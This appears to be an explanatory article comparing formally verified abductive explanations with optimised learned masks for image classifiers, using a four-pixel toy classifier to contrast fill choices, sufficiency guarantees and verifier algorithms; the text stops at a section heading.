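# Abductive explanations and learned masks for image classifiers: guarantees and practical trade-offs

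## Two ways to find the pixels that were enough for a prediction

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a class, such as "tabby cat" or "digit 7". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it gave a particular picture its class. One way to explain a prediction is to find a set of pixels that was enough for it, meaning that the class stays the same as long as those pixels do. Two families of methods look for such sets. Abductive explanations come from logic and automated reasoning, and each has a proof that its pixels are enough. Learned masks come from computer vision. An optimiser finds them by repeatedly running the network on altered copies of the picture. This doesn't prove that the pixels are enough, but it works on larger networks and larger images than the proof methods can handle.

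### From pixels to a class

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so the list has 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel on a scale from black to white. Networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels with three colour values each.

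The network puts these numbers through layers of arithmetic, and the last layer outputs one score, or logit, per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In symbols, the network is a function f from n pixel values to k scores, and it predicts class c for an image x when f_c(x) is larger than f_i(x) for every other class i. The difference f_c(x) − f_i(x) is the margin over class i. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recent abductive method, defines a prediction as preserved when the smallest margin stays above zero.

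Many networks add a last step, the softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_k))

The number p_c is the network's confidence in class c. Take two classes with scores 4 and 2. The confidences are about 88% and 12%. If the first score now falls to 2.1, its confidence drops to about 52%, but the class is the same as before. So "the prediction survived" can mean two things, that the same class still wins or that the confidence has hardly moved, and the two families differ on this. An abductive explanation concerns the winning class. A learned mask usually comes from an optimisation on the confidence or the score. (Confidence is also no measure of being right. A network can put 99% on a wrong class.)

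### Keeping some pixels and replacing the rest

To test whether some pixels were enough for a prediction, one holds them (the kept pixels) at their original values and changes all the others (the hidden pixels). The network still needs a number for every pixel, so the hidden pixels get replacement values, called the fill. The fill can be black, the average colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the same picture, or a piece of another photograph.

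Every method has to make this choice. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) brings 26 explanation methods into one framework, and each needs a rule for making predictions when some features are missing. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares default values, uniform random draws and several kinds of draws from the data. Some language models come closer to real absence because they are trained with a special mask token, which Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) mention in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* as a stand-in for a missing word. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, switches off the model's attention to a patch of the image, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information. This isn't possible with a classifier that needs a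 number for every pixel.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a plain fill is neutral by giving the network an image made only of that fill. A neutral fill should give all classes nearly equal scores, but for most of the fills tested, the network confidently predicted one class. None of the common fills compared both removed the evidence and left an image that still resembled the network's normal inputs. So when a prediction survives after the other pixels are blacked out, the black fill may have contributed to it.

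In an image of a handwritten 1, the digit is a light stroke on a black background. If the stroke is kept and everything else is filled with black, the result is the original image, so the predicted class stays the same. But if any fill is allowed, the missing curves of a 3 could be drawn around the stroke, and a network that tells 1s from 3s could well answer 3. To rule that out, an explanation must also keep some of the black pixels beside the stroke. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) worked with such networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, and none of the explanations they display for a 1 follows the shape of the digit. They explain that the area of a 1 often lies inside the area of some 3, so pixels that look irrelevant to the 1 must be kept to exclude the 3.

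For the same network and image, the stroke was enough under black fill but not under free fill. A claim that a set of kept pixels is sufficient therefore needs to state which fills it covers. These may be one fixed fill, random draws from a distribution, or every fill in some region around the image.

### The logical family

Abductive explanations began with non-image classifiers that had a handful of yes-or-no features. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) looked for features that, once fixed, guarantee the decision whatever values the others take. They called a minimal set of such features a prime-implicant explanation, after the term in logic for a minimal condition that guarantees the truth of a formula. Their running example is a university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, first-time application,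 entrance exam and grades. It rejects a first-time applicant who has work experience but failed the exam and has poor grades. The explanation is the exam and the grades, because those two results lead to rejection whatever the other two features are. To find such sets, Shih and colleagues first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same answers. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the largest classifier in their timing tests had 22, far fewer than the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image.

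Ignatiev and colleagues skip the compilation and write the classifier as a set of constraints. They then use a solver to check whether any input agrees with the kept features but gets a different class. If no such input exists, the kept features are sufficient. The name "abductive explanation" comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the predicted class, and each hypothesis is that a particular pixel has the value it has in this image. An explanation is a set of these hypotheses that, together with the constraints, implies the predicted class. The method works for any model that can be written as constraints, including neural networks. The constraints can omit the softmax because it never changes which score is highest.

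This gave the family its first explanations of images, on a very small scale. The networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished only two digits, and the explanations kept on average 63.92% of the pixels, or about 500 of the 784. Most later work has focused on replacing the general-purpose solver with verifiers, which are programs built to prove such statements about neural networks. Boumazouza and colleagues have since explained predictions of a ResNet, a much deeper type of network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, though the sets of pixels they obtain, while guaranteed, may still include some that are unnecessary. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use the term "abductive explanation" and note that other authors write "prime-implicant explanation" or "sufficient reason" for the same thing.

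### The optimised masks

The other family is a year older. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wanted to know which region of a photograph was responsible for a network's answer, and they looked for it by editing the photograph. Their tool is a mask, an array with one number m between 0 and 1 for each pixel. If x is the pixel's original value and r the fill, the edited pixel is

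m·x + (1 − m)·r

With a constant or noise fill, a pixel is unchanged at m = 1, completely replaced by the fill at m = 0, and a mixture of the two in between. With blur, the mask sets how strongly each spot is blurred. The mask allows intermediate values because there are 2^784 ways to divide even an MNIST image into kept and hidden pixels, far too many to try. With intermediate values, the mask can change gradually in the direction given by the network's gradient. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 such steps per image, balancing the size of the region against its effect on the class score.

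They described two versions of the search. The deletion version looks for the smallest region that destroys the prediction when hidden, and the preservation version looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when the rest of the image is hidden. Most of the pictures in their paper come from the deletion version, but only the preservation version looks for pixels that were enough for the prediction, so it is the one to compare with abductive explanations.

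The masks revealed things that a person looking at the photograph would have missed. In a picture that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask picked out a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Hiding each object by hand confirmed that the spoon affected the score more. Fong and Vedaldi then looked through some of the collection's chocolate-sauce pictures, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

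They also noted that the meaning of such an explanation depends on the meaning of the changes made to the image. Later work has kept this caveat. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) fills the hidden pixels with a blend of a heavily distorted copy and a heavily blurred copy of the same picture, and states that the resulting mask is sufficient only with that blend. The mask is optimised using only the fills supplied in training, so it may work perfectly with those and fail with a different one.

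### What heatmaps measure

Learned masks and some abductive explanations look like heatmaps, the coloured overlays that are the most familiar way to explain an image classifier, but heatmaps don't show which pixels were enough for a prediction. They come from attribution methods, which give each pixel a number and so divide the credit for a prediction among the pixels, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The simplest of these methods shows the gradient, which is how much the score would move if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. The gradient measures sensitivity rather than sufficiency. Trędowicz and colleagues point out that a pixel can have a large effect on the score while the same information is present elsewhere in the image, so the prediction could do without that pixel. The prediction may also need a pixel whose gradient is small.

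Fong and Vedaldi give a case where the gradient fails completely. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. A photograph of a robin and a blank sheet would therefore get identical heatmaps, which describe the classifier but contain no information about either image.

More elaborate heatmaps avoid this failure, usually by comparing the image with a reference image, which again requires choosing a fill. Picard and colleagues prove that this problem exists even for weighted sums. A common test of heatmaps hides the pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how fast the score falls. One group of heatmap methods is optimal on this test when the hidden pixels are set to zero, and a different group is optimal when uniform noise is added to them instead. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every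 attribution method makes assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A heatmap only ranks the pixels, even if everyone agrees on the ranking. Someone still has to choose a cutoff and test whether the classifier predicts the same class when the pixels below the cutoff are replaced with some fill. Methods that compute abductive explanations or learn masks include this test in their search for a sufficient set of pixels.

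### A classifier with four pixels

Real networks are too large to check by hand, so a toy classifier will serve for the worked examples. Its images have four pixels, a, b, c and d, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The score is

3a + 2b + 2c − 4d − 1.5

and the class is A when the score is positive. With only two possible answers, A and not-A, one score is enough; it plays the part of the margin between them. The image to explain has three white pixels and one black one:

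| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the score | 3 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Value in the image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Its score is 3 + 2 + 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 5.5, so the class is A. The gradient heatmap for this image is the row of weights, as for any other image. Light in a, b or c raises the score and light in d lowers it, so the black pixel, like the white ones, can be evidence for A. The black background beside the handwritten 1 was similar.

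## What each explanation promises about the hidden pixels

The four-pixel classifier puts an image with a, b and c white and d black in class A. Whether pixel a alone is enough for that class depends on how the other three pixels are filled. If all three turn black, the score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the class is still A. If b and c turn black and d turns white, the score is 3 − 4 − 1.5 = −2.5 and the class is not-A. Bassan and colleagues sort explanation methods by the fills their guarantees cover: one fixed fill, random fills, or every fill in a region.

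### One fill, random fills, every fill

Let x be the original image, S the set of kept pixels and z a fill. The image (x_S; z) takes the pixels in S from x and all the others from z.

Baseline sufficiency needs one fill r, chosen in advance. The set S is sufficient when

class(x_S; r) = class(x)

A single run of the network is enough to check this. With black fill, pixel a is sufficient on its own, and so are b and c, which each give a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Pixel d is not, since it is already black and an all-black image scores −1.5. With white fill, the empty set is sufficient, because an all-white image scores 3 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is class A. Kelly and Chockler (2025) cover this case in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, where the empty set is the only minimal explanation if the network gives the fully hidden image the original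 class. That explanation is correct, but it reflects the choice of white fill more than the image.

Probabilistic sufficiency replaces the fixed fill with random draws from a distribution D. The class has to survive with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

Pr[class(x_S; z) = class(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, with z drawn from D

Suppose each hidden pixel in the example takes an independent, uniformly random value between 0 and 1. If we keep a, the class changes only when d is at least 0.375 + (b + c)/2, which happens in about 16% of draws. Keeping a therefore preserves the class about 84% of the time, so a is sufficient at a threshold of 80% but not at 90%.

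The probability depends on the distribution used to fill in the hidden pixels. Bassan and colleagues draw the hidden pixels conditionally on the kept ones. Conditioning makes no difference if the pixels are independent, but it matters a lot for photographs. If the kept pixels show a cat's ear, a conditional draw would continue it into a cat's head, while an unconditional draw would leave it in an unrelated scene. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) measured how much the probability can differ between two distributions. On classifiers that tell handwritten 3s from 5s, they ran Anchors, a well-known method that tests sets of features on sampled variations of the input, with a target of 95%. When they estimated the same probability with fills from a learned model of digit images, it averaged 66% over 50 images.

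Computing such a probability exactly is hard, so Wang and colleagues work with the average score over the draws, which is easier to compute for some kinds of model. The average gives a lower bound on the probability. If T is the threshold for the class, E the average score and U an upper limit on the score, then

probability of the same class > (E − T) / (U − T)

The bound holds because draws that lose the class contribute less than T to the average, and draws that keep it contribute at most U. With pixel a kept in the four-pixel image, E is 1.5, T is 0 and U is 5.5, so the lower bound is 27%, which is valid but far below the true 84%.

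Robust sufficiency covers every fill in a region Ω:

class(x_S; z) = class(x) for every z in Ω

When Ω is the full pixel range and no smaller part of S has the same property, S is an abductive explanation, or AXp, in the original sense. The worst fill in the four-pixel classifier is easy to find because each pixel pushes the score in only one direction. Hidden pixels among a, b and c go black, and a hidden d goes white. The score is then at least 1.5 if a and d are kept, at least 0.5 if b and d or c and d are kept, and at least 7 − 4 − 1.5 = 1.5 if a, b and c are kept. Removing any pixel from one of these sets lets the worst fill change the prediction, so the image has four full-range AXps: {a, d}, {b, d}, {c, d} and {a, b, c}. The last is an AXp even though it has three pixels and the others have two, because the definition requires only that none of its own pixels be removable.

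| Kept pixels | Class under black fill | Class under white fill | Uniform random fill keeps A | Every fill keeps A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | not-A | A | 50% | no |
| a | A | A | 84% | no |
| b | A | A | 73% | no |
| d | not-A | A | 95% | no |
| a, b | A | A | 98% | no |
| a, d | A | A | 100% | yes |
| a, b, c | A | A | 100% | yes |

The three guarantees also need different kinds of checks. A guarantee for a fixed fill takes one run of the network to check, and a probability takes many. A guarantee for every fill requires a proof about the network when pixel values are continuous, because no number of runs can cover all the fills. For this reason, *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, starts from the definition of an abductive explanation but replaces the requirement to cover every case with a probabilistic test that needs a finite number of runs.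 It notes that the test is valid only for the distribution behind it.

### The full pixel range or a small radius

For large networks, the full pixel range is hard to check even with a verifier, so most recent work on images gives a weaker guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, add a distance to the definition. A set S is sufficient if every image that agrees with x on S and lies within distance ε of x gets the same class as x. Under the distance usually used for images, each hidden pixel can change by at most ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 1 restores the full range.

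In their example, a classifier has three numerical features and outputs 1 when x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1). If the features may take any value, all three have to stay fixed, because changing any one of them can change the output. If instead the changes to the three features may add up to at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then reach at most 3, which is below 4x₁ = 4.

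In the four-pixel image, letting every pixel move by ε lowers the score by at most (3 + 2 + 2 + 4)ε = 11ε. The score starts at 5.5, so for any ε below 0.5 the class cannot change and the AXp is empty. For larger ε, a set of pixels is sufficient when their absolute weights add up to more than 11 − 5.5/ε.

| ε | AXps of the four-pixel image |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | the empty set |
| 0.6 | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} |
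| 0.7 | {d}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} |
| 0.8 | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, d}, {c, d} |
| 1 (full range) | {a, d}, {b, d}, {c, d}, {a, b, c} |

An empty AXp means that the prediction is robust. No image within ε has another class, so no pixel needs to be held fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues treat this as one of the two extreme cases of their method, where every pixel is irrelevant. Images within ε that do get another class are called adversarial examples, and Huang and Marques-Silva describe an ε-restricted AXp as a minimal reason why none exist. Explaining why there are no adversarial examples is different from explaining what in the picture made it an A. At ε = 0.7, d is the only pixel that is enough on its own. It has the largest weight, and at that radius the explanation mostly shows where the classifier is sensitive. A reader who sees a sparse set of pixels from an ε-restricted method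 should therefore check ε before drawing conclusions about the evidence in the image.

As ε grows, a sufficient set of pixels must preserve the class under more fills of the hidden pixels, so a sufficient set can become insufficient, but an insufficient set stays insufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva prove the equivalent result for the sets of pixels that can change the class, which can only increase in number. Their remark that the number of AXps never falls as ε grows does not follow, and the table has a counterexample, with five AXps at ε = 0.8 and four at ε = 1. At ε = 1, {a, b} and {a, c} are no longer sufficient, and the single set {a, b, c} replaces them.

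### Why a black pixel belongs in the explanation

Pixel d appears in three of the four full-range AXps, but an optimiser using black fill would never select it because d is already black. A mask mixes each pixel's original value with the fill, and for d both are 0. The edited image therefore keeps d's original value whatever its mask value. Since that mask value has no effect on the score, any penalty on mask size pushes it to zero.

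A guarantee that covers every fill has to account for d, because a hidden d may turn white and lower the score by 4 points, more than any other pixel can. We can guard against this by keeping d black, or by keeping a, b and c white so that together they outweigh d.

The same logic applies to any class that depends on something being absent. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) discuss a brain scan that a classifier labels "no tumor". Tumours show up light, so the evidence for that label is the darkness of every place where one could have been. They suggest that a net of dark pixels could serve as the explanation, if the gaps between them are smaller than the smallest tumour. In their view, existing tools cannot produce such explanations because they rank pixels by importance, and for "no tumor" every part of the brain matters equally.

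Extreme worst-case fills don't seem to be the only reason dark pixels get into explanations. Wang and colleagues took their fills from a model of realistic digits, and their explanations for 3s and 5s still contained black pixels where the other digit would have had a stroke.

### What a learned mask aims at

A learned mask aims for baseline or probabilistic sufficiency, depending on how the optimiser fills the hidden pixels. If it always uses the same black or blurred copy of the image, it searches for a set of pixels that is sufficient under that copy, whereas if it draws fresh noise at every step, it searches for a set that is sufficient with high probability under that noise. Bassan and colleagues make this correspondence explicit for networks that they train to explain themselves. They use a fixed fill for baseline sufficiency, random draws for probabilistic sufficiency, and an attack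 that searches for the most harmful fill within ε for robust sufficiency. The attack can miss a harmful fill, so even this training doesn't prove that the set is sufficient for every fill within ε.

With fixed and random fills too, a learned mask aims to preserve the class but doesn't guarantee it. The optimiser lowers a loss that balances the class score against the size of the mask, and the mask with the lowest loss may not preserve the class. The definitions also don't apply to soft masks, because a pixel with m = 0.5 is half faded, neither kept nor hidden. The user has to convert the soft mask to a binary one and run the network again, because the binary mask produces a different image. This run shows only whether the class holds under the one fixed fill, or under the random fills the user tried.

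These different guarantees make some published comparisons hard to interpret. *EXP-CAM* (2025) trains masks to preserve both the class and the confidence, and shows them beside abductive explanations for a network that reads MNIST digits. The masks keep about 1–2% of the pixels, roughly 8 to 16 out of 784, while the abductive explanations cover large connected parts of the digit. EXP-CAM takes the small size of its masks as a sign that they capture the decisive strokes. But a mask guarantees less about the hidden pixels than an abductive explanation does, so it should need to keep fewer pixels. In the four-pixel image, one pixel is enough when the others are filled with black, while a full-range AXp needs at least two, and both explanations describe the same classifier correctly.

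### Which promise implies which

A set of pixels that is sufficient under every fill in the pixel range is also sufficient under any single fill in that range, such as black, white or blur. It is sufficient within every radius ε, and it preserves the class with probability 1 under any distribution over fills in the range. These weaker guarantees follow because each covers only some of the fills that the full-range guarantee covers.

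A set that is minimal for one guarantee need not be minimal for another. However, every full-range AXp contains a minimal baseline-sufficient set, whatever the fill r. An AXp keeps the class under every fill, including r. Among its subsets that keep the class under r, one with the fewest pixels is minimal, because any proper subset that also kept the class would have fewer pixels still.

Kelly and Chockler state this inclusion in reverse. In their lemma, every explanation that works in many contexts lies inside one that works in a single context, the fully masked image. Having many contexts makes the sufficiency condition stricter, which makes the sets larger, but they argue that it makes minimality stricter. The four-pixel image is a counterexample to their lemma, because {a, d} is sufficient under every fill, but none of the minimal sets for black fill ({a}, {b} and {c}) contains it. Amgoud,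 Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, state the inclusion correctly for a neighbouring case. They show that every explanation that holds over all inputs contains one that has been checked only on a sample of inputs.

The converse is false, because a minimal set for black fill is not always contained in an AXp. For example, suppose a classifier with two pixels, p and q, outputs A when q is fully white, and also when p is white and q is fully black. Both pixels are white in the image. Under black fill, {p} is sufficient and minimal. But {p} is not sufficient when q is grey, whereas {q} is sufficient whatever the value of p, so {q} is the only AXp. A mask that selected p would be correct for black fill but would include a pixel that is in no AXp. Amgoud and colleagues give a small example that shows the same for samples.

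Results under random fills imply nothing about results under a fixed fill, or vice versa. Pixel d preserves the class in 95% of uniform draws but not under a black fill, while pixel b preserves it under a black fill but in only 73% of the draws.

An ε-restricted AXp also implies nothing about a black-fill mask, or vice versa. At ε = 0.4 the empty set is the AXp of the four-pixel image, but an entirely black image is in class not-A. The set {a} is sufficient under black fill, but not at ε = 0.7, where b and c can fall to 0.3 while d rises to 0.7, giving a score of 3 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 2.8 − 1.5 = −0.1. The guarantees differ because black is usually outside the ε region. Here, the white pixels b and c would have to move by 1 to reach it, more than the 0.7 allowed. But if all the hidden pixels are within ε of black, as in the background of a handwritten digit, black fill is in the region and the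 ε-restricted promise covers it.

### When more of the original image changes the class

Under robust sufficiency, if some pixels are enough, then those pixels plus more from the same image are also enough. Keeping another pixel rules out some fills and adds none, so a proof for the smaller set covers the larger one. Huang and Marques-Silva note that this also holds within a radius ε.

Even when a set of pixels is baseline-sufficient, revealing more of the image can change the label. Kelly and Chockler give an example in which a ResNet50 labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. They found a set of pixels that gets the same label with everything else masked. When they added a few more pixels from the photograph (ten according to the figure caption, twenty according to the text), the label changed to "eft", a young newt.

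The eft image also shows that the original set does not guarantee the class over the full pixel range. It keeps every pixel in the set at its original value, and its other pixels are within the range, but the classifier gives it the wrong class. So the set was sufficient under full masking but was not a weak abductive explanation, and therefore not an AXp. The four-pixel classifier cannot show this effect because every pixel in its image already has the best value for class A, so restoring a pixel never lowers the score.

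Kelly and Chockler nevertheless claim that their explanations are equivalent to abductive ones, and this is correct for one of their definitions. They treat the classifier as a causal model in which the pixels determine the output, and they call each way of setting the pixels a context. A multi-context sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that, when fixed at their original values, yields the original class in every context on a chosen list. If the list contains every possible image, this definition is the same as that of the full-range AXp. The proof matches the two clause by clause, since both require the original class for every setting of the other pixels and both require the set to be minimal. The result is useful because it shows that work on causal explanation and work on logical explanation share a definition, but it does not provide a new way to check whether a set of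 pixels satisfies that definition.

The guarantee then depends on which images are on the list. A natural shorter list contains all partial maskings, in which each pixel outside the set either keeps its original value or is masked. This list would have caught the eft case. But in the four-pixel image, d is always black because its original value and the mask are both black, so {a} passes. The resulting explanation is stronger than a black-fill mask and weaker than an AXp. Kelly and Chockler's program checks even fewer images. It goes through the pixels in order of estimated importance and at each step runs the network on two images, one with only the top pixels visible and one with only those pixels masked, using a constant fill of 0. Their equivalence proof therefore doesn't apply to the sets the program returns, which are guaranteed only for black fill and a few particular images.

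### Should unrealistic images count?

The most common objection to the full-range promise is that it covers unrealistic images. Most ways of setting 784 pixels look like static, and a set of kept pixels may fail to meet the promise only because of a pattern that no camera would record. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their own framework treats pixels as independent, which they write is generally untrue in practice, since one expects to find a group of pixels showing an eye below a group showing a cat's ear. They assume independence because it makes explanations much easier to extract.

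A guarantee with no exceptions requires larger explanations. Wang and colleagues compared the two standards on a set of census records small enough that they could find the smallest logical explanations by brute force. The strict guarantee required 4.3 of the 11 features on average, while two features were enough to preserve the decision with an average probability of 95%. Going from 95% to 100% therefore more than doubled the number of features in this case, and they expect the gap to widen with more features.

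Baseline methods also use images unlike anything the network saw in training, such as a photograph with most of its pixels blacked out, and Bassan and colleagues warn that these mixed images can lead a method to misjudge which sets are sufficient. Unrealistic images can make a robust method keep pixels that no realistic image would require, whereas they can make a baseline method accept a set as sufficient when a realistic fill would change the prediction. Keeping unnecessary pixels is the less serious error in a safety-critical system, and Bassan and colleagues recommend the strict standard for such systems because a single harmful fill may matter there. Restricting the region to a small ε also keeps the images close to a real one, but the method then addresses only the narrower question about robustness.

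There is a more direct reply, which is to write down what counts as a possible input and quantify over that. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study this version of the definition. Given a set of constraints C, the set S is sufficient when

for every y that satisfies C: if y agrees with x on S, then class(y) = class(x)

Suppose that in the four-pixel world a and d are never bright together, say because a + d is at most 1 in every real image. Keeping a white then forces d to be black, so the explanation {a, d} no longer needs to include d. The worst allowed fill for {a} leaves a score of 1.5, so {a} is a constrained AXp, and the full list is {a}, {b, d} and {c, d}. In general, every AXp contains a constrained AXp, so constraints can make explanations shorter and never force them to be longer.

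Constraints can also make explanations misleading. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier has two binary features but uses only f₁, answering 1 when f₁ is 0. A constraint rules out the combination f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0. For the input (0, 0), the ordinary definition gives one explanation, f₁ = 0. The constrained definition adds a second, f₂ = 0, because f₁ is 0 in every allowed input where f₂ is 0. The second explanation is logically correct but names a feature that the classifier ignores. The same could happen in the four-pixel world if the images had a fifth pixel that the classifier ignores and that is black only when d is black. Keeping the fifth pixel black would then guarantee that d is black, so an explanation could name the fifth pixel instead of d.

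To remove such explanations, Cooper and Amgoud compare coverage, the set of allowed inputs that an explanation applies to. The explanation f₁ = 0 covers (0, 0) and (0, 1), while f₂ = 0 covers only (0, 0), so they discard f₂ = 0. Comparing coverage makes explanations harder to check. One counterexample is enough to refute ordinary sufficiency, but confirming that an explanation has the best coverage also requires showing that no other sufficient explanation covers more, and each rival needs its own check against all allowed inputs. The test moves from co-NP-complete to a class that computer scientists believe is strictly harder.

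A more basic obstacle for images is that nobody has a formula for "looks like a photograph". Cooper and Amgoud's examples are simpler, with a few discrete features and one-line constraints such as "only women can be pregnant". *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) describes pixel explanations as correct but of questionable use to a human reader, and instead states its guarantee over the features that a network computes from the image. Another option is to replace the missing formula with a collection of real images and require only that every image in the collection that matches the kept pixels have the same class. This test is fast and needs no access to the network's internals.

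Amgoud and colleagues prove that explanations checked only on a sample can contradict each other. In their example, a bank's sample supports both "accepted because the applicant is at most 45" and "refused because the salary is at most 50K". A 30-year-old who earns 40K matches both, so at least one is wrong. No method that works from a sample alone can avoid such conflicts and still give every input an explanation. The test is even weaker for photographs. A few dozen exact pixel values will rarely recur in a second photograph, so there would usually be no other image that could refute an explanation, even one based on an arbitrary patch of sky.

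## How abductive explanations are computed

Methods for abductive explanations use a verifier to prove that a set of pixels keeps the class under every fill. The verifier takes a network and a region of images, and either proves that the class is constant over the region, finds a counterexample (a fill of the other pixels that changes the class), or stops without an answer. The basic algorithm is short, and most recent research has focused on running the verifier less often or on easier problems.

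### Freeing one pixel at a time

The deletion algorithm starts with all pixels kept, which is always sufficient. It goes through the pixels in some order and tries to free each one, which means hiding it and letting it take any value in the region. The verifier looks for a counterexample among all fills of the freed pixels, including the new one. If it proves that there is none, the new pixel stays free. If it finds one, the algorithm restores the pixel permanently. The pixels kept at the end are the explanation. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) models its algorithm on a 1991 method for finding minimal contradictory sets of constraints in linear programs.

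The four-pixel classifier shows the steps. Its image has a score of 5.5, and over the full pixel range a free pixel can lower the score by its whole weight, which is 3 for a, 2 for b, 2 for c and 4 for d. In the order a, b, c, d the run goes as follows:

| Pixel tested | Free during the check | Lowest possible score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 2.5 | a stays free |
| b | a, b | 0.5 | b stays free |
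| c | a, b, c | −1.5 | keep c |
| d | a, b, d | −3.5 | keep d |

The explanation is {c, d}. Testing the pixels in the order d, a, b, c gives a different one. Freeing d leaves a lowest score of 1.5, so d stays free. Freeing a as well could lower the score to −1.5, and freeing b or c instead of a could lower it to −0.5, so the algorithm keeps all three fixed and returns {a, b, c}. Both explanations are full-range AXps and therefore subset-minimal, meaning that neither remains sufficient if a pixel is removed. Only {c, d} is a smallest explanation, one with the fewest pixels possible.

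One deletion pass is enough for subset-minimality. Suppose the algorithm keeps a pixel because of a counterexample. Freeing more pixels later only adds fills, and the old counterexample is still among them, so a second test of that pixel would fail too. This argument depends on robust sufficiency. Under a fixed fill such as black, hiding another pixel changes the test image, so a pixel that was needed before may become removable, and a single pass can end with a set that isn't minimal.

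Boumazouza and colleagues state that separate checks never justify freeing several pixels together, because pixels can be irrelevant one by one but critical jointly. The algorithm therefore cannot save time by testing every pixel separately, in parallel, and freeing all those that pass. In the four-pixel image, a passes on its own with a lowest score of 2.5, and d passes with 1.5. With both free, a can turn black while d turns white, and the score drops to 5.5 − 3 − 4 = −1.5. The algorithm can, however, safely keep several pixels at once if each produces a counterexample when added to the same free set, because later steps cannot undo those counterexamples.

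The run also yields a counterexample for each kept pixel. For a handwritten 1, Wu, Wu and Barrett sort the kept pixels by the class of their counterexamples. Some pixels rule out an 8, others a 5 or a 2. These classes show why a dark pixel far from the stroke was kept, which the explanation alone does not.

### Inside the verifier

The worst fill is obvious for the four-pixel classifier, but a network has many layers, so a verifier usually begins by calculating bounds, which are limits that each score cannot cross while the free pixels vary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three inputs, set to 0, 1 and 1. The last two are kept fixed, and the first can vary between 0 and 1. A neuron that weights the inputs by 2, 2 and 1 then has a value between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the last layer puts the score of class 1 between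 15 and 22 and that of class 2 between 46 and 55. The lowest possible score for class 2 is above the highest for class 1, so the network predicts class 2 for every fill, and the two kept inputs are sufficient.

Simple ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Consider a network with one free pixel p between 0 and 1 and the margin

ReLU(2p − 1) − p + 0.6

where ReLU, a common operation between layers, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. The first term is at least 0 and the second at least −1, so the simple bound on the margin is −0.4. The true minimum is 0.1. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together: the first term is 0 only when p is at most 0.5, and the second is −1 only when p is 1. Better methods, such as one called CROWN, enclose each score between two linear functions of the pixels, which preserves some of these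 connections.

If the bounds are still inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. In the example, it can split on the sign of 2p − 1. When 2p − 1 is negative, the ReLU gives 0 and p is below 0.5, so the margin is above 0.1. When 2p − 1 is zero or positive, the ReLU gives 2p − 1 and the margin is p − 0.4, which is at least 0.1 because p is at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. But every split can double the number of cases, and large networks have hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on all of them.

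Verifiers also search for counterexamples directly, with the methods used to attack networks. The search starts at an image in the region, follows the gradient towards a smaller margin, and moves back whenever it leaves the region. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, run a 10-step attack before branching and a 500-step attack during it. The check ends as soon as an attack finds a counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists.

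Given unlimited time, branch and bound always ends with a proof or a counterexample, so a verifier that uses it is complete. A verifier that only calculates bounds is incomplete and sometimes returns no answer. In practice, complete verifiers also sometimes return no answer, because they all run with a time limit.

### Choosing the order and testing in batches

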